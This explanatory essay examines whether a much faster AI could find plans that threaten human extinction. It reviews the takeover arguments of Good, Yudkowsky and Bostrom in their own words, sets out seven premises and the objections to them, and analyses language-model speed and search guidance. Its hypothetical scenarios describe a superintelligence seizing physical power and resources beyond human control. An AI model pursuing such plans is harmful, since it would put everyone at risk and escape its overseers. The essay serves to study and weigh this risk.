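# Could a much faster AI search for plans well enough to threaten human extinction?

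## The argument and its steps

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. By that definition, nobody has built one yet. Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others argue that such a system could find plans that people would neither foresee nor manage to stop, and that some of those plans would end the human species. They think superintelligence would therefore be an *extinction-level threat*, meaning a capability that could kill all humans if used, whether or not anyone or anything intends to use it.

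The argument starts from fairly ordinary facts about computers. Electronic parts switch faster than nerve cells, programs are easy to copy, and engineers can edit software in ways that nobody can edit a brain. Critics mostly accept these facts but doubt that the conclusion follows from them.

### From Good to Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems building better AI systems. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention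 people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He put its value to the world at a colossal sum, though he remarked that it might be negative. He expected computers to run at perhaps a million times the brain's pulse rate, but he thought speed alone would not be enough and that the machine would probably also have to do a vast number of things in parallel. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge repeated this forecast in *Technological Singularity* (1993), and it turned out to be wrong.

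Yudkowsky developed Good's remark into a scenario. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he gave several reasons why AI might pass the human level quickly: systems could improve themselves, they could add computing hardware, and transistors run faster than neurons. His default case was a single "seed" AI designed to improve itself. It becomes superintelligent and then develops advanced technologies, including molecular manufacturing, about as fast as physical materials allow. At that point it has, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". In his paper, Good said little about how a machine that invents things would gain control. Yudkowsky made that step central, and much of the later dispute is about whether it is justified.

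Bostrom had been writing on the subject since the 1990s, and most people now meet the argument in the form he gave it in *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished several kinds of superintelligence, considered how quickly one might arrive, and separated the question of what it could do from that of what it would pursue. More recent work often focuses on less dramatic dangers than a single machine seizing the world. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, warns that events may move too fast for institutions that rely on long deliberation and slow trial and error.

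### Search and solution space

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a mind's power as the ability "to hit small targets in a large search space" and uses a car as an everyday example.

A *solution space* is the set of all candidate answers or plans for a problem, most of which do not work. If the problem is to reassemble a car that has been taken apart, the solution space is every way of putting the pieces together. Nearly all of these arrangements are heaps, a few roll, fewer drive, and hardly any drive as well as the original car. *Search* is any process that generates candidates from a solution space and selects among them, whether by trial, calculation or reasoning. Someone who bolts parts together at random and then turns the key is searching. A mechanic is also searching, but she never considers most of the arrangements because she knows that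 the wheels go on the axles.

The same description covers planning, where the candidates are sequences of actions and the target is a future state of the world. It also covers natural selection, which has no mind but produces animals such as cats.

How many possibilities a searcher has to try matters as much as whether it finds the target. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) therefore follow Yudkowsky in describing intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. If two mechanics end up with equally good cars and one of them took a tenth of the time and effort, she did it more intelligently. Breaking a code by trying every key is the other extreme, since it needs no insight, only enough computers. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, mentions it as a job that divides easily among many machines. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is about which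 of these two cases the real problems resemble.

### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's book describes three ways for a system to be superintelligent.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan 2024) quotes Bostrom, who imagines such a mind watching a dropped teacup drift towards the carpet like a distant comet.

A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing system. Present-day companies and scientific communities don't qualify. Bostrom excluded them in his earlier paper partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

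A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", as Pablo and Leo put it in *Quality superintelligence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of such terms. This is the hardest of the three to define. Bostrom relies on an analogy with animals: giving a chimpanzee more time would not close the gap between it and a person.

The three forms are good at different things. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives an example. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one would. Groups have to divide the task and spend effort communicating. Bostrom argues that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so they differ in what they can do directly but not in what they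 can eventually achieve. That is plausible given enough time, but it assumes that a mind that is only faster could discover how to make a better one.

### Seven premises

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom lays the argument out in quite the following way, but both need something like these steps:

1. A machine can think much faster than a person.
2. It can search large solution spaces well, and not only quickly.
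3. It can run in many copies at once.
4. It can improve itself, or build better successors.
5. The data available to it suffice for working out what it needs to know.
6. The outside world (experiments, factories, transport, other people) does not slow it decisively.
7. Some plan that it could find would kill everyone.

Shorter versions of the argument tend to hide its contested parts. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a seminar handout that maps the book's central argument, states as a single thesis, labelled "Superpower", that a seed superintelligence would have the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on Earth, humans included, under its control. Accepting that thesis means accepting nearly everything on the list. A reader who expects machines to be brilliant but laboratory work to stay slow has no obvious separate step to dispute.

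Of the seven premises, the first three can partly substitute for one another, because speed, good search, copies and self-improvement are all ways of getting more useful thinking done. Suppose one system must examine a thousand candidate plans on average to find one that works, and another, with better judgement, needs only ten. If each candidate takes both systems the same effort, the second can be a hundred times slower and finish at the same time. Many copies can make up for a lack of speed when the work divides into independent pieces, but not when each step has to wait for the one before. So the argument needs enough useful thinking from the three premises combined, but no particular one has to be extreme.

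Self-improvement is the most dispensable premise on the list, which may surprise readers who know the argument from Good. If human engineers reached the same capability by building faster and better systems in the ordinary way, the rest of the argument would be unchanged, except that people would probably have had longer to prepare. Self-improvement offers a possibly quick route from a modest starting point to a very strong system. Yudkowsky concedes that it doesn't help a system that is too weak to begin with, and compares that case to telling a chimpanzee to rewrite its own brain.

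It also leans on the premise about good search. In a mailing-list exchange with Yudkowsky in January 2001, *Re: Singularity optimization*, the researcher Anders Sandberg wrote self-improvement as

$$P_{new} = \arg\max_i V(P(i))$$

Here $P$ is the current program, which generates candidate successors $P(1), P(2)$ and so on, and $V$ is the estimated value of each. The candidate with the highest estimate becomes the new program. The current program may propose nothing better than itself, or $V$ may be a poor estimate, in which case the process keeps selecting for the wrong thing. Even when each round works, the improvements may get smaller. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky later called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability a system gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself.

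The last three premises differ from the earlier ones because extra thinking cannot simply replace them. If the facts that a plan depends on are missing from the available data and no reasoning can recover them, the system has to go and get them. If that takes years, it takes a fast system years too. A system that learns more from each observation needs fewer experiments, so strength on the data premise can partly make up for weakness on the premise about the outside world. But if either premise fails completely, the argument fails, however fast the machine is.

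The word "decisively" matters in the sixth premise because slowness alone does not defeat a plan. A plan that takes five years can succeed if nobody notices it in that time, or if those who notice cannot agree on what to do. Slow experiments and factories mostly give people time to respond, and how much that helps depends on how well they use it.

The seventh premise contains two claims, that such a plan exists and that the system could find it. A lethal plan poses no threat if the system can't find it in an enormous solution space. The plan must also be capable of causing extinction, so one that killed nine people in ten would not qualify, even though it would be the worst event in history.

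The last three premises must all hold, so doubts about them compound. If, for illustration, each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, all three would be true only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), before counting any doubt about the first four. But the premises are surely not independent, since a mind good enough to need little data is probably also good at getting around slow laboratories and at finding plans. Multiplying separate probabilities therefore tends to make the argument look weaker than it is, but telling it as one vivid story makes it easy to overlook how many premises must hold.

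### Capacity, intention and goals

All seven premises are about what a system could do, and none is about what it would want. The two are easy to confuse. As early as 2001, Yudkowsky complained that people assumed no friendly AI would ever acquire overwhelming physical power, because they confused having such power with using it as a dictator does. A system might hold such power and never use it. He made the same complaint in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson had used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate all the others. Yudkowsky objected that the word should describe a system's values and behaviour, not its strength, and Hanson reworded the sentence.

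Even if a machine is not disposed to cause harm, its capabilities can still be dangerous because somebody else may get hold of them. If a machine can produce a plan that would kill everyone, the plan is dangerous in the hands of anyone who can direct the machine or steal its output.

Those who expect a superintelligence to be dangerous, and not just capable of harm, add two assumptions about its goals. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that a system's capability and its final goals are largely independent, so great intelligence does not bring decent values with it. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that systems with very different final goals are likely to share some intermediate ones, especially acquiring resources, which help with almost anything. Together, the theses suggest that people could die even if no person or machine wished them harm. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks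 from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) describes machines that find other uses for the energy that human life needs. Both theses are open to dispute, and this section treats them as assumptions. Whether a system could find and carry out a plan that kills everyone is a separate question from whether it would choose to, and does not depend on either thesis.

### The main objections

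Critics dispute nearly every premise. Wilks (2019) finds it hard to connect speed alone with any advance in a program's intelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* says the biggest problem with Bostrom's book is its thin account of what intelligence is. On copies, a commenter in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion argues that the number of scientists has grown enormously since 1800 without a matching growth in important discoveries. Hanson objects to the idea of rapid self-improvement on the grounds that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Others expect each round of improvement to be harder than the last, or computing hardware to run short. On data, critics object that many theories can fit the same observations, and that thinking longer does not produce new observations. Sandberg (2018) points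 out that a task's difficulty and the slowness of the physical world can both limit how much anyone can speed it up. Finally, some critics accept that a superintelligence could do terrible damage but doubt that any plan would kill everyone.

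## How much faster a machine could think

Estimates of how fast a machine could think range from hardly any faster than a person to ten million times faster. Much of the spread arises because some authors compare the parts of brains and computers, while others time a finished system on a job. The argument about superintelligence depends on the *serial speed-up*, which is how many times faster than a person one AI system finishes a chain of thinking steps, each dependent on the one before. Running more copies of the system does not increase the serial speed-up, because the steps cannot be done at the same time.

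### Neurons and transistors

Bostrom's book gives the simplest hardware comparison. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and an ordinary processor runs about two billion cycles a second, so the processor's basic step is ten million times quicker. Nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, while wires carry them at more than half the speed of light, which is over a million times faster.

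In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that physics would allow a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one. Such a brain would do a year of human thinking in about half a minute.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used a much smaller number in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement to the book, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, explains the arithmetic. Take a transistor that switches a billion times a second and a fast neuron that fires a hundred times a second, and suppose that the work of one spike needs 1,000 transistor operations in a row:

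$$\frac{10^9}{10^2 \times 10^3} = 10^4$$

The machine is still 10,000 times faster. The words "in a row" matter because only operations that must happen one after another add time. A thousand transistors that all switch at the same moment take no longer than one.

Bostrom used the same factor of 10,000 to imagine how a falling teacup would seem to a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, running on fast hardware. In the passage that Milan quotes, the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To it, the cup takes several hours to fall, which leaves time to order a new one, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Most of the arithmetic is sound, since three and a half hours at that speed amount to four years. The time for the cup's fall is a little too long, because a cup dropped from one metre lands in about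 0.45 seconds, or an hour and a quarter for the emulation. Bostrom assumed this speed and described what it would be like.

### Why clock speed is not thinking speed

The leading AI systems of 2026 are built around language models, not brain emulations. A language model produces text in *tokens*, pieces of text that are often a little shorter than a word. For each token, the hardware passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and a layer cannot start until the one below it has finished. The model also normally cannot start on a token until it has the previous one. Hard problems lengthen this sequence, because models solve them by writing out intermediate steps, sometimes using many thousands of tokens.

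In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated how fast a language model could run on NVIDIA's A100 chip. The chip's clock ticks about 1.4 billion times a second. Fetching data from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. The smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100. A typical model might have 100 layers with two such multiplications each, done one after the other. Each token would then take 20 milliseconds, or more than 20 million clock ticks, which limits the model to 50 tokens a second.

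Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He cited a common estimate that the brain does about as much computation per second as NVIDIA's H100 chip, using 20 watts instead of 700. He preferred to compare total computation, which machines can increase by running in large numbers.

The supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares defends the 10,000-fold figure on different grounds. The comparison is about what modern transistors could do in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares intend the thousand operations as a generous allowance for the sequential steps in passing on one spike, not as a forecast of what a faithful simulation of a neuron would need. The allowance leaves out the steps that determine whether a neuron fires. They know of no agreed figure for those, though they would be surprised if specially wired circuits needed well over a thousand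 in sequence.

So the two sides are mostly answering different questions. Erdil describes the machines people had built, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe a machine that somebody might build if they knew what its circuits should compute. Whether anyone will know that is very uncertain, and transistor speeds aren't evidence either way.

One reader of Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips, proposed building such a machine with a separate multiplying circuit for each of the 175 billion weights in a model the size of GPT-3. (*Weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training.) That would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, and he thought it might run a million times faster than the brain. Erdil replied that a much larger machine of this type, with 10<sup>15</sup> circuits, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes time to cross an area that size,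 so the machine could complete only about 300,000 cycles a second, which is still 300 times the rate the engineer had assumed for the brain. The engineer answered that thousands of separate chips with optical links could avoid the problem. But he did not expect anyone to build the machine, because slower hardware that many customers share earns more money.

Erdil's numbers also show that faster steps don't always make work faster by the same factor. Suppose one matrix multiplication does roughly the job of one round of firing in a group of neurons. The multiplication takes 100 microseconds, and a fast neuron spikes every 10 milliseconds, so the chip already gets through steps 100 times as quickly as the brain. Yet a model producing 50 tokens a second is only about three times as fast as a researcher, on the estimate worked through below. If both ratios are roughly right, the model takes far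 more steps to do the same job.

### What limits a language model's speed

A model's weights usually sit in memory beside the processor, and the chip has to read them again for each new token. *Memory bandwidth*, the amount of data a chip can read per second, therefore sets a ceiling on speed:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{size of the weights}}$$

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates how fast a model can run on NVIDIA's B200 chip, which reads 8 terabytes a second from memory. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so one B200 can produce at most 57 tokens a second for one user. Storing each weight in half a byte raises the limit to 229 tokens a second, at some risk to quality. A phone running a model with 8 billion weights reaches about 19 tokens a second. Many recent models use only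 some of their weights for each token, which further reduces the amount of data the chip must read.

While the weights arrive, most of the chip's arithmetic circuits have nothing to do. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the case of an A100 with a small model of 7 billion weights. Its circuits could handle on the order of 10,000 tokens a second, but its memory delivers the weights only about 145 times a second. Operators fill the gap by *batching*: they group requests from many users, so that the chip reads each weight once and applies it to all of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the *latency*, here the time per token, in the simplest case as

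$$\text{latency} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $p$ the bytes per weight, $B$ the memory bandwidth, $b$ the number of requests in the batch and $C$ the arithmetic operations per second. The left-hand term is reading time and does not depend on $b$. Extra users therefore cost nothing until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, which happens on an H100 with two-byte weights at about 300 requests.

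Sharing a chip slows each user down because each user also has a *context*, the text so far, and the chip has to read the stored data for each context separately. Without these extra reads, 300 people could share a chip without noticing. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, gives figures for Llama-405B, an open model by Meta with 405 billion weights. One context of 64,000 tokens takes up 15.75 gigabytes, and 32 of them take up 504, more than the weights. On these figures, to produce one token for each user, the system reads about 390 gigabytes with a single user and 881 with 32. Each user then waits a bit over twice as long, while total output rises about 14-fold.

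The tradeoff between total output and speed per user gets much steeper with more users. Davies and colleagues calculate that a system of 128 chips handling short contexts could give a single user 776 tokens a second. With as many users as it could hold, the same system would produce 337,000 tokens a second in total, but each user would get 28.

Operators have had good reason to serve many users at once on the same hardware. *Serving Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, estimates that making users wait 5 to 10 per cent longer can make the hardware more than five times as efficient. Until recently few customers would have noticed the delay, since people read only 4 to 7 tokens a second, according to *SiFAR* (2026). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that users now expect at least 35. Demand for speed has grown with AI agents, programs that work through long tasks in many steps,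 because the delays at each step add up. So the ordinary speed of a commercial model reflects prices and users' patience more than the limits of the hardware. An organisation that badly wanted one fast chain of thought could get it by giving up some efficiency.

Another way to speed up a model is to spread it over more chips, so that each reads only a share of the weights. The chips then have to exchange partial results several times in every layer, and computation pauses during each exchange. These delays grow with the number of chips, so beyond some point adding more makes the model slower, whatever the budget. In a simplified calculation, Erdil puts this point for a model with 70 billion weights at 26 H100s, which together reach at most 234 tokens a second. He also finds that top speed falls roughly with the square root of a model's size and rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth,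 so doubling the bandwidth raises top speed by about 26 per cent.

In his fuller model, Erdil calculates a maximum of 122 tokens a second for a language model with 405 billion weights, while Davies and colleagues calculate 776 for the same one. Davies and colleagues assume faster chips and more of them, but much of the difference comes from the time chips spend waiting to exchange data. Davies and colleagues assume 1.5 microseconds for each exchange between large groups of chips and leave out software delays, whereas Erdil allows at least 6.8 microseconds with the software of the time. Each token needs hundreds of these exchanges, so a few extra microseconds per exchange make a large difference.

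Erdil's figure of 122 already includes *speculative decoding*. A small, quick model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass, keeping the tokens up to the first one it rejects. The large model therefore doesn't have to generate tokens strictly one at a time. If it has an 80 per cent chance of accepting each token, a draft of five yields about 3.4 tokens per pass by his formula. Drafting takes time too, so the net gain is smaller. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's work, says the method can double the speed of a large model with no loss of quality.

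Specialised chips can ease the memory bottleneck. The company Cerebras makes a processor the size of a dinner plate that keeps the weights in memory on the chip itself. Cerebras (2026) reports a bandwidth of 43.2 petabytes a second for the latest version, over 5,000 times that of a B200. Yet the company claims only that it is up to 30 times as fast as systems built from graphics chips like NVIDIA's. Part of the difference arises because those systems pool the bandwidth of several chips. The rest suggests that other delays limit speed once memory stops being the bottleneck.

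### Output speeds in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced Ultrafast mode, which runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most intelligent model, on Cerebras hardware. Only a small group of customers had access at first. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a speed of up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times that of the standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), by Joyce Er of Cerebras, reports that the mode was 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.8, which implies speeds of roughly 68 and 150 tokens a second. Cerebras reports more than 4,400 tokens a second for GPT-OSS-120B, a much smaller open model, on its newest machine.

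These are companies' figures for their own products, and "up to" usually means under good conditions. Even so, they exceed the limit in Erdil's post, which gave 20 milliseconds per token as the reason nobody had seen models run much faster than 50 tokens a second. A leading model now runs at up to 15 times that speed. Erdil's limit assumed that operators keep their chips busy. At his figure of 4.5 microseconds for the smallest multiplication, 200 in a row take less than a millisecond, although chips could read a large model's weights that quickly only if the weights were spread over many of them.

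### A researcher's day in tokens

A model's serial speed-up depends on how many tokens it writes per second and how many tokens a piece of human work takes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses 500,000 tokens for a researcher's eight-hour day, or about 17.4 a second. Dividing a model's output speed by 17.4 therefore gives its speed-up. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes 500,000 tokens in 83 minutes, which is about 6 times human speed. At 1,000 tokens a second, it takes 8 minutes, which is about 58 times human speed.

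| Model or example | Tokens per second | Time for 500,000 tokens | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 2 h 35 min | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 68 | 2 h | 4 |
| Worked example | 100 | 83 min | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | about 150 | 56 min | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 11 min | 43 |
| Worked example | 1,000 | 8 min | 58 |
| GPT-OSS-120B on Cerebras | 4,400 | 2 min | 250 |

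The last column assumes that the model can do the researcher's job at all, which is doubtful for GPT-OSS-120B.

The 500,000-token figure is the weakest number in the calculation. Chan and colleagues took it from an earlier benchmark of AI research tasks, in which models wrote that many tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. The models may not have got as much done as a person would have in that time. Chan and colleagues allow for the figure being about ten times too high or too low. If a day's work takes only 50,000 tokens, a model at 100 tokens a second is 58 times as fast as the researcher. If it takes 5 million, the same model is slower than she is, because it needs almost 14 hours.

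Writing tokens is also only part of the job. Models fail and have to start again, and they wait for the tools they use, such as web searches or programs that take a while to run. If a job takes $n$ tokens per attempt and $k$ attempts, at $v$ tokens a second, with $w$ seconds of waiting in total, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{28{,}800}{kn/v + w}$$

where 28,800 is the number of seconds in eight hours. Suppose the model needs two attempts and waits for half an hour in all. At 100 tokens a second the speed-up drops from 6 to 2.4, and at 1,000 it drops from 58 to 10. The faster model loses more because waiting makes up a larger part of its time. Several copies could make their attempts at the same moment, which would save the time for retries if something can pick out the attempt that worked.

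Er's tests show this kind of loss. On GDPval, a set of office and professional tasks, the Ultrafast mode finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard service, although it produces tokens up to 14 times as fast. That would fit if about a ninth of the standard run's time went on something other than writing tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes and Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Ultrafast was therefore 7 times as fast overall, although it produces tokens 11 times as fast as Fable 5. This comparison is less reliable because the two models may write different amounts for the same question.

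Other factors raise these figures. Better models may need fewer tokens for the same job. Machines can also work all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40. Running nonstop at the speed of the Ultrafast mode, a model would get through 250 working days at 500,000 tokens each in about 46 hours. A person who gave it a year's work on Friday evening would have it back on Sunday afternoon, provided the model could do the work and never had to wait for anything.

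A speed-up of 10,000 is still a long way off by this measure, because it would take about 174,000 tokens a second. Davies and colleagues think hardware can easily pass 2,000 for a single user but that 10,000 will need smaller models, shorter contexts or better algorithms. *Serving Intelligence* gives higher estimates, with 5,000 possible using established technology and 50,000 to 100,000 requiring new algorithms and hardware. Even 100,000 would make a model only about 5,800 times as fast as the researcher. A model could also speed up by using fewer tokens. At 1,000 tokens a second, a model 10,000 times as fast as a person would have to fit a day of research into fewer than 3,000 tokens, a few pages of text, and so do far more of its thinking within each token.

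## Why speed alone is weak in a large solution space, and what better guidance adds

A machine that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person can examine 10,000 times as many candidate plans in the same time. That is an overwhelming advantage for some problems, but it hardly matters when good answers are so rare that 10,000 times as many guesses will still miss them.

### Optimisation power in bits

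Yudkowsky proposed a way to put numbers on this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank every possible outcome by how much the searcher wants it. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the searcher reached, and divide by the total number of outcomes. The smaller this share is, the smaller the target that the searcher hit. *Optimisation power* expresses the share in bits:

$$\text{OP} = \log_2 \frac{|\Omega|}{|\{\omega \in \Omega : \omega \succeq \omega^*\}|}$$

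Here $\Omega$ is the set of all possible outcomes, $\omega^*$ is the outcome reached, and $\succeq$ means "at least as good as". An outcome in the top half scores 1 bit, one in the top thousandth about 10 bits, and one in the top millionth about 20.

Random guessing earns bits slowly. The best of $M$ random guesses usually ranks somewhere around the top $1/M$ of all candidates, so $M$ guesses are worth about $\log_2 M$ bits. A machine that is $N$ times as fast makes $NM$ guesses in the same time and gets

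$$\log_2(NM) = \log_2 M + \log_2 N$$

The speed-up therefore adds $\log_2 N$ bits, which is about 13 for a factor of 10,000 and about 20 for a factor of a million. Each doubling of speed adds one bit, however fast the machine already was.

Several readers of Yudkowsky's post thought the measure left out something important. A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* wanted a rate, in bits per second, but saw that this would make the score proportional to clock speed, and that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent. In the discussion under *Measuring Optimization Power*, another reader compared outputting ten million identical bits with outputting ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Only two strings meet the first goal, so it scores 9,999,999 bits, which is more than the song scores, even though a few lines of code can do it and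 writing a song takes talent.

Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the pattern at once. A searcher that could only submit strings and learn whether each was right would find it the harder of the two. His reply is sound, and it shows that the measure gives the size of the target but not how hard it is to hit, which depends on what the searcher knows about where to look.

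### A protein of 100 residues

Proteins show how little 20 bits can be worth. A protein is a chain of small units called *residues*, and living things use 20 main kinds. A chain of 100 residues, which is fairly short for a protein, has

$$20^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{130}$$

possible sequences. That is about 432 bits, because each residue contributes $\log_2 20 \approx 4.32$.

Suppose a machine has just enough time to check every sequence of 12 residues. If it ran a million times as fast, it could check every sequence of 16 residues in the same time, but not every sequence of 17. The table gives the gain in length for several speed-ups, starting with the factor of 43 that GPT-5.6 Sol reaches in its Ultrafast mode.

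| Speed-up | Extra bits | Extra residues |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 4.6 |
| 1 billion | 29.9 | 6.9 |

These figures assume a search through every sequence, which is often unnecessary because many sequences can do the same job. Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional Proteins from a Random-Sequence Library*, made about six trillion random proteins with 80 variable residues each and tested which ones stuck to ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. They estimated that about one in 100 billion did. Finding one particular protein of this kind takes 346 bits, but finding any that sticks to ATP takes only about 37.

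Speed helps a great deal with a target like that. A search that examined a million candidates a day would need about 270 years on average to find one, and a millionfold speed-up would cut this to under two and a half hours. But binding ATP is a simple function for a protein, and sequences that perform harder functions are probably much rarer.

So a millionfold speed-up will find an answer up to 20 bits beyond what people could reach by the same method, but will almost certainly miss one 100 bits beyond. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to find a plan that defeats all human resistance. Such a plan would have many parts that must fit together, which suggests that random guessing would need far more than 20 extra bits. If so, the argument for an extinction-level threat depends on *guidance*, meaning any information that steers a search towards good candidates before testing them.

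In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky likewise expects better thinking methods to bring larger gains than faster hardware, and he writes that sped-up humans would not be superintelligent. He informally ranks the quality of minds highest, their size and speed next, and their number lowest.

### How guidance prunes a search

Guidance can make an otherwise impossible search short. Suppose only one sequence of 100 residues works, but a test shows how many residues are correct. The searcher can change one position at a time and keep whatever raises the score. With 20 options at each of 100 positions, this takes at most about 2,000 tests, instead of up to $10^{130}$ without the score. Speed also becomes useful again, since a machine that is a million times as fast can finish those 2,000 tests in a millionth of the time.

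Real proteins are harder to search because the best residue at one position depends on the residues at others. A searcher that accepts only improvements can get stuck with a sequence that no single change would improve, even though a much better one exists. To find it, the searcher needs some way to judge which half-finished candidates are promising.

Chess players face the same difficulty, and chess programs have tackled it in two ways. Until the late 2010s, the best programs examined enormous numbers of positions and judged each with rules that experts had written and tuned. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), learned its own judgement. For each position it evaluates, its neural network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of how the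 game will end. The program plays out possible continuations from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the program has not yet explored much. After many simulations, it usually plays the move it has explored most.

The network starts with random settings and no information about the game beyond its rules. The program plays against itself, and after each game, training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the actual result and its move probabilities come closer to those from the search. The improved network then improves the search, which produces better training data.

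AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. Yet in 100 games at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish examined about 875 times as many positions, but the difference in computation was smaller, because evaluating a position with AlphaZero's neural network took far more arithmetic than applying Stockfish's rules. In 2020, Stockfish's developers kept its fast search but replaced most of its handwritten evaluation rules with a small neural network, which made it much stronger.

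For AlphaZero, the number of possible positions in a game was a poor guide to how hard the game was to learn. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on machine learning in games, puts that number at $10^{47}$ for chess and $10^{71}$ for shogi (Japanese chess). Yet AlphaZero overtook the leading shogi program after less than two hours of training and the chess program Stockfish after four hours. The shogi program may have been a weaker opponent, but having $10^{24}$ times as many positions clearly didn't make shogi proportionally slower to learn.

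Human chess players had already shown the value of guidance. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2013 paper that world champion Garry Kasparov considered about two moves a second, against two billion for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997. The usual figure for Deep Blue is 200 million, but Kasparov still played a close match while considering a tiny fraction as many moves. The human brain does a lot of computation for each move it considers, so Kasparov's advantage was in how he used computation, not necessarily in using less of it.

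### What guidance costs

AlphaZero's guidance took a lot of computation to produce. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the practice games, and only four to play the match. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search. He used Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board, because its difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the board's size. He trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. On the largest board, ten times as much training replaced about fifteen times as much search during play. This trade-off held until the program did no real search and simply played the move its network suggested.

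Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training for the same improvement. He suggests the comparison isn't straightforward because search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network across all of them. Training therefore takes more compute at first, but it needs to happen only once.

Even with guidance, the program's returns on computation were logarithmic. A player's strength, measured on the Elo scale used in chess, rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. In Jones's experiments, a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the time. He points out that the win rate would be the same if the player with twice the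 computation drew twice as many random numbers as its opponent and the highest number won. The skilled players may in effect have been drawing strategies from a pool, with more computation giving them more draws.

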